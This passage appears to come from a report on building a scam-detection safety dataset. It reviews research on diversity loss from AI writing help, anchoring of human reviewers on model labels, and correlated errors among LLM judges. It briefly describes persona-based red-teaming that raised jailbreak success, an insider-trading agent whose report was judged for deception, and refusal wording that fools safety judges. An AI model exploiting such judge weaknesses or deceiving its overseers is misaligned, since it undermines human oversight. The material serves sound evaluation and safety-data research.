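*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike across writers and less varied in vocabulary and content. GPT-3 had no statistically significant effect. These results fit the evidence from OLMo-2, where much of the loss of variety came from training after pretraining.

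The researchers also separated the words that people typed from the words that the model supplied. Most of the loss of variety came from InstructGPT's words, while the people's own words remained as varied as before. If that holds for safety data, the loss depends largely on how much of the model's text people accept, and editing a full draft should reduce variety more than asking for an occasional phrase.

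People who reject most of a model's suggestions can still end up using a lot of its text. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) randomly assigned 60 Indian and 58 American crowdworkers to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Each person wrote three short essays in English, on a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. In the assisted group, GPT-4o offered up to ten words whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second. People accepted 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, yet the model's words made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one.

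With the model's suggestions, Indian writers took 35% less time per task than Indians writing alone, and Americans took 30% less. But the model tended to suggest pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the festival, and Indian participants' writing became more like American writing in content and style. Some described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. Texts also became more alike within each country.

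The participants wrote short texts on subjects that the researchers chose to bring out cultural differences, so the effect may be smaller in other writing. They also had no reason to be original, and someone hired to write scam messages and told to avoid obvious stories might resist the suggestions better. But the study closely resembles the team's plan for hiring people to write for its Indian and Latin American users. Someone drafting a fake message from an Indian bank could pause and receive a suggestion about a Social Security number, which an Indian bank has no reason to request. A tired writer might leave it in, and even an attentive one would lose some time deleting it.

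A partial remedy is to have people write the first few sentences alone. When Agarwal and colleagues tested their prompt before the experiment, GPT-4o defaulted to Western suggestions but switched to Indian ones once the text contained Indian details. Writers who start alone may therefore get better suggestions, and they will also have put down an idea that the model didn't supply.

### One person's range and the group's

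People who attack AI systems for a living report that a model's suggestions help them think of new attacks, a benefit that these similarity scores don't capture. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface in which a tester describes a persona, such as a political strategist, and a model rewrites an attack as that persona might word it. The tester can then change the persona or the attack and try again. Eleven industry practitioners used the interface while thinking aloud. They said the suggestions led them to attacks they would not have come up with themselves, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely.

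The participants also held back more when they wrote a persona in the first person. A team that wants realistic requests from cruel people might do better to ask its writers to describe such people in the third person than to write as them.

This is good evidence that suggestions can help someone who is stuck, though it rests on what 11 people said about their own thinking. It can't show whether a team of testers would come up with a wider range of ideas. If all 11 had received the same suggestion, each could truthfully have called it new, but the group would have gained only one idea.

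Suppose ten people write family-emergency scams. They all know the same two tricks, and each knows two more that nobody else in the group has thought of, so together they cover 2 + (10 × 2) = 22. The team then gives them all an assistant that keeps suggesting the same five tricks, including the two they all know. Each person now writes about those five and has time for only one of their own. Each writer covers six tricks instead of four, but the group covers only 5 + 10 = 15. A survey of the writers could miss this loss, because each of them could honestly say the assistant helped.

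The loss in this example comes from giving everyone the same suggestions, which the team can change. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, fully automated study, compared attacks rewritten using one fixed persona with attacks for which a model generated new personas as it went. A fixed "historical revisionist" raised the share of successful attacks from 11% to 28% but lowered a score for varied wording from 0.61 to 0.51. Attacks using newly generated expert personas succeeded 23% of the time, with a variety score of 0.62. No people wrote the attacks, and the score measures repeated words, not repeated ideas, but the result is still a reason to give each writer different suggestions.

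Logging which words people accept will miss part of the effect of the suggestions. A tester who rejects a suggestion and then writes their own version has accepted no text, but may have taken the idea. The practitioners described being helped in this way, and it could lead ten writers to use the same trick in different words.

### When to show suggestions

The team should hide suggestions while it is looking for kinds of cases it doesn't know about, and show them once it has chosen a case and needs more versions of it. A fraud investigator asked "what are we missing?" should start without suggestions. Someone who has to write 21 requests for a known cell in the grid can use them, particularly if unaided writers have already written the cell's basic stories.

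If a session needs both unaided writing and model suggestions, writers could spend the first half hour alone and save their work before any suggestions appear. Each person would then see different suggestions, and only on request. The software should record the saved version, the suggestions shown and the final text, so that the team can later tell which parts came from the writer and which from the model. No experiment here tested this exact routine, but it is based on evidence that model text causes much of the similarity and that suggestions improve once a writer has supplied some context.

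The team can measure the effect of suggestions on its own task. For example, it could randomly assign 20 of 40 writers to use suggestions and the other 20 to work without them, with the same pay, instructions and hours. Each writer should stay in one group, because someone who has seen suggestions will remember them when working without them. A fraud investigator who doesn't know which group wrote each item would then sort all the usable items by the trick they describe.

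Suppose the assisted group writes 600 usable items and the unassisted group writes 400. A larger pile will usually contain more tricks, so the team repeatedly draws 400 of the assisted items at random and counts the tricks in each draw. If the average is 31, compared with 44 in the unassisted items, then

loss of variety = 1 − 31/44 ≈ 30%

The team should also count the tricks in all 600 assisted items, because the reason to use the assistant is to get more items. If the count is 35, people wrote 50% more items with the assistant than without it in the same hours, but used nine fewer tricks. The assistant may still be useful for cells where the team only needs more items.

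To check whether the gap is due to chance, the team can shuffle the 40 writers into two new groups of 20 a thousand times and see how often a gap at least this large appears. It has to shuffle writers, not items, because one inventive person could account for a dozen tricks. It should also compare the two lists. If 14 tricks appear only in the unassisted work and five only in the assisted work, the team can add tricks from both lists to the grid. It can then keep the unassisted items in the dataset, marked separately, and use them later to estimate what the rest is missing.

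## Having people review a model's labels

Every pair in the scam dataset also needs a label, whoever wrote it. The quickest way to get 10,000 labels is pre-annotation, in which people confirm or correct labels that the generator proposes. Most proposals will be right, but the wrong ones can anchor people's judgment too.

A colleague's suggestion can have the same effect. A machine's suggestion can have a stronger one because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations, sometimes over one's own correct judgment.

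Approving a label is also a different task from giving one, because the reviewer only has to find no objection, rather than read the pair, recall the policy and decide what fits. For example, the generator labelled the letter telling an heir to pay a "release fee" as harmless. A reviewer with a blank form has to ask what the letter is for, and will probably notice the fee. A reviewer who sees "harmless: estate paperwork" is more likely to ask whether the letter could be estate paperwork, and may approve the label because it could.

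*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) borrows an explanation from survey research, where people check codes that someone else has assigned to survey answers. Checkers rely on shortcuts to save effort, and they trust sources they like. They also expect the work to follow some logic, so an error can look like a decision they haven't understood.

### How suggestions change people's labels

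*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far a model's suggestions shift people's labels. Its 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations, mostly on 200 quotes from group conversations about COVID-19 in New York City. They marked which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a label normally counted if at least three gave it.

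One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that participants also gave.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
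| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

People still accepted the suggestions after being told that they came from AI. Complete agreement was most common when the answers were already highlighted.

People took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them. Only the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which may explain part of the increase. Assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions that checked their understanding.

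One rare label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 uses to 19. A similar shift could mislead the scam team when it counts the examples in each cell of its grid. If the generator labels ordinary investment scams as recovery scams and reviewers approve the labels, the recovery-scam cells will look full.

The unassisted labels were not necessarily right, since the task was subjective and the workers often disagreed. Some of the 15 extra uses may therefore have been correct. The experiment shows that the labels moved towards GPT-4's, but not how many became worse.

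### Why the model looks better than it is

Developers often use human-reviewed labels as an answer key for the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 this way using F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unassisted and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a list. GPT-4 had labelled each quote only once, so the increase came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

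The same thing would happen with the scam data. The less carefully people review the labels, the more accurate the generator appears. Suppose the generator mislabels 8% of the pairs, so its accuracy is 92%. Reviewers correct 65% of those mistakes and change nothing else, so their labels differ from the generator's on 5.2% of the pairs. Measured against the reviewed labels, the generator's accuracy is 94.8%. If the reviewers had corrected nothing, its measured accuracy would have been 100%.

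Agreement among reviewers also becomes harder to interpret. It is normally reassuring because people who work separately seldom make the same mistake. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of mislabelling a difficult pair. The chance that all three get it wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all see the same wrong suggestion and each has a 60% chance of accepting it, that chance rises to 0.6³, or about 22%, but the team still sees three matching labels.

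Beck and colleagues point out that studies reporting high quality from pre-annotation often measured quality by agreement, and so may have overestimated it. *JABER* (2026) presents a method for combining human and model labels that allows for judges agreeing either because the label is right or because they share a bias. A team that reports high agreement should therefore say whether its reviewers had seen the same suggestions.

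### Which errors people catch

Beck and colleagues used a task with definite answers, so they could count mistakes. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, which let them control where the errors were.

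Each participant saw ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and four of the remaining seven were wrong. The researchers also varied whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus. They randomly assigned participants to the eight combinations and measured performance on the last seven tables.

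Having to enter the right figure made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors, the drop in rejections remained but the difference in accuracy did not. A team that looked only at overall accuracy could fail to notice that its reviewers were missing more errors. In safety data, labelling a harmful response harmless may matter more than the reverse.

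Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference to later performance. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of pay. The task also had only ten tables, so it doesn't show what happens after several hundred correct suggestions in a row.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference. Still, the finding is a concern for a developer whose own staff review the labels, because people who build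 AI may like it more than most.

People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules. These percentages are rough because there were so few tables, but the order makes sense. It is bad news for the scam team, because deciding whether a "release fee" makes a letter harmful also requires understanding the rules.

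The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to the suggestions and how many to the difficulty of the task.

### Evidence from safety judgments

Neither of these studies used safety data, and there is little direct evidence on harm labels. The closest large study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Among other things, participants judged whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred.

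Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order. A third set of participants used Gemini 3 Flash, which divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. These are the shares of questions that a vote among three people got right:

| Questions | No help | Possible answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
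|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those the helping model got wrong by itself | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed robot plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

The overall figures barely changed because the help improved people's answers where the model was right and made them worse where it was wrong. The second row matters most for a review team, because people are there to correct the model.

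Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. In the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The answer key labels the report not deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. All three who saw Sonnet's options called it deceptive, and on average they were less confident than the people working alone. The answer key is debatable here, but the suggestions clearly moved people toward calling the report deceptive.

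Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help. The preference results are hard to interpret because participants did not see the earlier conversation, and they matched the original user's choice only about half the time in every condition.

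Other results are more favourable. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. This suggests that a model's help need not damage people's judgment, but accuracy rose because people adopted the model's correct answers rather than because they caught its wrong ones.

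*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a test in which annotators who had labelled hate speech with a model's hints labelled 500 new items without them. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. The researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect. But kappa measures agreement among the annotators, and it can stay the same while all their labels move towards the model's.

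None of these studies is a randomised test of people confirming harmful and harmless labels. The scam team should expect some anchoring, but it can't estimate the size of the effect from these studies and will have to measure it.

### When a model's help finds more errors

A model can also look for faults instead of proposing a verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code, and evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that models had made naturally. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

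CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

A critique may work better than a proposed label because it gives the reviewer something to check. A reviewer who reads "This letter demands money before releasing an inheritance" will go back to the letter, but one who sees only "harmless" can easily move on without rereading it. But a critic model won't report a fault it can't detect, and one from the same model family as the generator may miss the same scams.

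The best evidence on what to show reviewers comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in sentences written by Gemini, and showed separate groups different parts of a fact-checking model's output. They focused on 280 sentences for which the model's confidence was low. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw only search results and quotations from sources were right 73.3% of the time, a significant improvement.

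Showing people only the evidence helped when the model's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on sentences it had judged correctly, but significantly worse than unassisted people on sentences it had misjudged. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model.

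In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy. A team that finds a useful form of help should therefore test it again as its raters gain experience.

The equivalent for the scam project would be showing reviewers the relevant policy clause or a bank's warning about advance fees, without a label. Even this can steer reviewers, because whoever selects the evidence decides what they see.

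Models can also choose which items people check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the annotations checked in two datasets of logic translations. When a model pointed out the most likely errors, an annotator could reach 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. This works well for errors that a model can detect, but the inheritance letter might never reach a reviewer, because the generator was confident that it was harmless.

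### A procedure for reviewing labels

The most direct protection against anchoring is *judge-first review*, in which the reviewer reads the pair and saves a label before the software shows the generator's. The reviewer can then keep or change the label, and the software records both versions. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators judged what a sentence revealed about its speaker before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

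Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for a decision before showing them advice reduced overreliance. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this on safety judgments but did not do so themselves. The case for having reviewers judge before they see the model's label therefore rests on experiments with other tasks and on the common-sense point that a label can't influence a judgment the reviewer has already saved.

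Judge-first review of 10,000 pairs would take one reviewer about 167 hours at a minute per pair. Pre-annotation may save less time than a team expects, though, since Schroeder and colleagues found that it saved none.

Accepting a label should take as much effort as rejecting it. If reviewers must write a sentence explaining why they reject a label, they should also have to write one when they accept it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide which suggestions are wrong and another group correct them, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the person who found it. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers must select a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This evens out the effort, but reviewers still see the model's label first.

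The team should also keep a blind share, a random set of perhaps 500 pairs for which reviewers never see the generator's label. This is useful even with judge-first review, because reviewers who know that a suggestion is coming may put less thought into their first answer. If reviewers disagree with the generator on 9% of the blind pairs but only 5% of the others, the suggestions are probably changing their labels. A fraud investigator can then judge a sample of disputed pairs, without knowing which label came from the model, to find out whether the changes were improvements.

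A blind audit can also reveal errors that don't involve judgment. For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how accurately models assess their own limits, one researcher labelled 420 items without seeing the automated scores, then compared the two sets. They differed on 42 items, 40 of them because software had extracted a model's answer incorrectly.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

To estimate how many errors survive review, the team can plant some. A *seeded error* is a wrong label that the team puts in the drafts on purpose, while keeping a record of the correct one. Suppose it seeds 300 errors and reviewers fix 195, or 65%. If a share e of the draft labels is wrong and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, then

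share still wrong = e × (1 − c)

If 8% of the draft labels are wrong and reviewers miss 35% of those errors, 2.8% of the labels (0.08 × 0.35) are still wrong after review, or 280 pairs in 10,000. The software must then restore the correct labels on the 105 seeded errors that reviewers missed, so that the test doesn't add errors to the dataset.

The blind share is the natural source for the 8% figure. If an investigator checks the 500 blind pairs and finds that the generator mislabelled 40, the estimate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. That margin alone means the number of remaining errors could be anywhere from about 200 to 360.

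With judge-first review, the seeded errors can directly measure how much the model's suggestions mislead reviewers. Suppose reviewers labeled 225 of the 300 seeded pairs correctly at first, then switched to the wrong label on 30 of them after seeing the suggestion. The suggestions misled them on those 30. If an investigator examined every pair on which the reviewer's first label differed from the generator's, the catch rate could rise to 75%, leaving about 200 errors in the dataset instead of 280. This would not help with the other 75 pairs, which reviewers got wrong before seeing any suggestion. To label those correctly, reviewers need a clearer policy or better training.

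Real errors may be harder to catch than seeded ones. The easiest way to seed an error is to pick a pair at random and reverse its label, which often produces something obvious, such as a complete fake bank message labelled harmless. When the generator itself makes a mistake, something in the text made the wrong label look right, and it may also mislead a reviewer. The team also can't seed a kind of error that nobody on the team recognises, such as a mislabelled release-fee letter when nobody knows that release fees are a scam.

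The mix of errors can therefore change the result considerably. Suppose half of the 300 seeded errors were obvious and reviewers caught 141 of those 150 (94%), but only 54 of the 150 that required a good understanding of the policy (36%). The total is still 195. If three-quarters of the generator's real errors are of the difficult kind, the catch rate for real errors is

0.25 × 94% + 0.75 × 36% = 50.5%

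About 400 pairs would then stay wrong, not 280. The team should report catch rates by type of error and make its seeded errors as realistic as it can. The best source is the generator's real mistakes. When an investigator finds one in the blind share, the team can give that pair, with the generator's original label, to reviewers who haven't seen it.

Reviewers can also reject correct labels, which the formula doesn't account for. If they wrongly reject 5% of the 9,200 correct drafts, they introduce 460 new errors, more than the 280 they failed to remove. The team should measure wrong rejections too, using pairs whose correct labels it already knows. An investigator who sees every first-round disagreement can also restore many of the wrongly rejected labels.

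An equally good second reviewer would cut the 280 remaining errors to about 98 if the two reviewers' misses were independent. They probably aren't if both reviewers saw the same suggestions, so more errors would remain. Hiding the generator's label and the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer should bring the number closer to 98, although some scams will fool both reviewers even without a model's suggestion.

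## Filtering and grading with a second model

A second person would need another 167 hours to review all 10,000 scam pairs, so many teams use a model for the last check. This judge model reads each draft and returns a score or a label, and a program discards drafts that score too low or whose label differs from the judge's. This removes garbled text and obvious mislabelling with little human effort. It is much less effective against blind spots, because a judge with the same blind spot as the generator will approve the resulting mistakes.

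*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, built at Apple for a small guard model. Several models judged each draft request and voted. The team discarded a request if the judges confidently disagreed with its label, or if it was labelled unsafe and the judges did not classify it as unsafe.

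### Bad items kept and good items lost

A filter can keep a bad item. If the judge misclassifies the release-fee letter as estate paperwork, as the generator did, the letter stays in the data with the wrong label.

A filter can also discard a good item because it is unusual. Suppose a fraud investigator writes the 21 harmful pairs for one recovery-scam cell of the grid, and the judge labels only 6 of them harmful. Apple's rule would remove the other 15 from the dataset. The cell would still have 27 items, above the team's minimum of 20, but 21 of them would be harmless, so the classifier may well learn that requests about recovering lost money are usually fine. Nobody would notice the problem from the overall discard rate, since 15 pairs are 0.15% of the data.

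Losses like this are harder to find than bad items that stay in, because later reviewers see only what the filter kept. Unusual style can cause them as well as unusual content. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that standard filters for pretraining data favour structured, knowledge-rich text over social conversation. A filter with a similar bias might discard the terse "make her answer" request. Ilin and colleagues also dropped the 20% of examples that a small model found hardest to classify, as probable outliers. An example can be hard to classify because its label is wrong, but also because it shows a kind of scam that was rare in the model's training data.

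Filtering can still be worth doing. In another experiment, Ilin and colleagues kept only synthetic requests that resembled real ones from ToxicChat, a collection of user requests, and the guard's F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But because the filter selected for resemblance to ToxicChat, the result doesn't show how filtering affected kinds of request that ToxicChat lacks.

A catch rate alone isn't enough to evaluate a filter either. *DKL* (2026) describes a judge that scored question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and a program that discarded every pair scoring below 10. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. It also removed 827 of 2,694 pairs overall, and a team would need to know how many of those were good.

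### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Two judges have *correlated errors* if they fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. The error correlation ρ is 0 when one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 when both fail on exactly the same items. If each judge misses a share p of harmful items, then

both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two judges each miss 10% of harmful pairs and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1², or 1%, of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. One judge alone would miss 500 of the 5,000 harmful scam pairs. Adding a second would cut that to 50 if their errors were independent, but only to 320 if the correlation were 0.6.

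The same formula applies to a generator and a single judge. If the generator labels 500 of the 5,000 harmful pairs harmless, an independent judge that misses 10% of harmful pairs would catch 450 of those errors. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the judge would catch only 180. A general test of the judge wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge still catches 90% of harmful pairs overall, even though its misses are concentrated among the pairs the generator mislabeled.

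### How alike models' mistakes are

Raw agreement between models is misleading, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond that level:

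similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Independent models score 0. The two correlated judges above would agree on 92.8% of harmful items, which gives (0.928 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.6. The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own (an average correlation of 0.84). Part of that correlation arises because good models resemble good judges,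 but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the increase in similarity. The measurements come from multiple-choice tests, and the study does not establish a cause.

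Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend among more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to the rate of agreement on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace, where having the same base architecture added another 7.6.

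Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. The regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer on about 13 percentage points more of the questions they both missed than two average models would. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

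The scam team can't use agreement on wrong answers as its measure, because with only two labels, two judges always agree when both are wrong. It needs to use the share of items that both judges get wrong instead.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in much newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time on RewardBench, a general benchmark. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of judges:

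effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.6, three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. These are the results on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
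| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| All 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

With 300 pairs, differences of two or three points in accuracy could be due to chance. The high correlation for the three strongest judges is clearer, but some of it may come from wrong reference labels, since every good judge appears to make the same mistake when a label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small models, which make many errors of their own. Wrong labels would matter more for judges that are right 92% of the time.

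*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a better answer key, with 100 human labels for every item. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, and the panel was about as accurate as its best member. People also disagreed on many of the items, but that explained only a small part of the shortfall.

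### Wording that sways judges of safety

A judge can share a blind spot with an unrelated generator if both associate the same wording with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how wording affects 11 judges, using responses to requests about misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm. They showed each judge a response beside a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology for being unable to answer, so the correct verdict was a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic copy by a net 39% or more, including GPT-4 Turbo at 97%. Command R strongly preferred the version without the apology.

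The effects were smaller in realistic comparisons between two models' responses. Adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29. Adding a fake source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points. Making a response longer without changing its meaning had almost no effect, although people often assume that judges favour longer responses.

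The judges agreed with human majorities on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more with people were not reliably more resistant to these features. All 11 are old models now, but the refusal sentences misled more recent guard models, which suggests that the weakness has lasted.

A judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety would also reject the labels of the harmful responses that the scam team had opened with a refusal. The filter would discard those responses, and a refusal opening would again be a cue to the label.

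How a judge rates a request depends on its subject as well as its wording. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on overt harms, such as violence, and on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges rated between 0% and 7% of the violent requests safe. For requests involving automated decisions and regulated advice, the share ranged from 13% with Gemma to 81% with Llama. Requests for help with scams often look like ordinary financial business, so a judge that performs well on violence may still be a poor choice for this project.

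Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the material into five languages, including Hindi and Arabic. On the financial group, one judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time. But nearly all its verdicts were "safe", and its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. A judge that calls everything safe will be perfectly consistent, so the team should check how many harmful pairs a judge catches in each language.

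### Choosing judges and criteria

Using a judge from a different model family reduces favouritism. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a medical test in which judges ranked eight answers. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer placed it 1.27 positions higher on average than other judges did. That average included judges' rankings of their own answers, so some of the gap may come from judges recognising what they wrote.

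Using a judge from a different model family does less to reduce shared mistakes. On RewardBench, error correlations averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a small family effect on a mix of test questions, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. The team should still avoid using the generator as its own judge, but choose the replacement by measuring errors rather than by company.

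Pairing a strong judge with a weaker one can leave fewer errors undetected than pairing it with another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, although the small models were right just 66% of the time. If we extend the formula to unequal error rates, a strong judge (92% accurate) and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56. But the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of items and the strong pair on about 6%, so across 10,000 scam pairs people would have to settle roughly 3,500 disputes instead of 650.

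In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote a strong one that is right. On RewardBench, the three strongest judges scored 93.3% by majority vote, while the group of 11 scored 91.5%. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, but this closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Written criteria replace one vague question with several that a person can check. For example, the team could ask whether a letter demands money before releasing a larger sum, rather than whether it is harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend such specific questions, though they did not test them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judging outputs against criteria produced much less favouritism than comparing two outputs side by side.

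Grading against specific criteria did not stop model judges from favoring their own outputs, even when a program could check the right answer. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. Using a committee of judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. In a medical benchmark, criteria that describe a fault were more susceptible to the bias than criteria that describe a merit. This is a concern for safety work, where most criteria describe faults.

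People are worth their cost partly because their mistakes are less alike than models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from judging scams, but the gap between models and people is wide.

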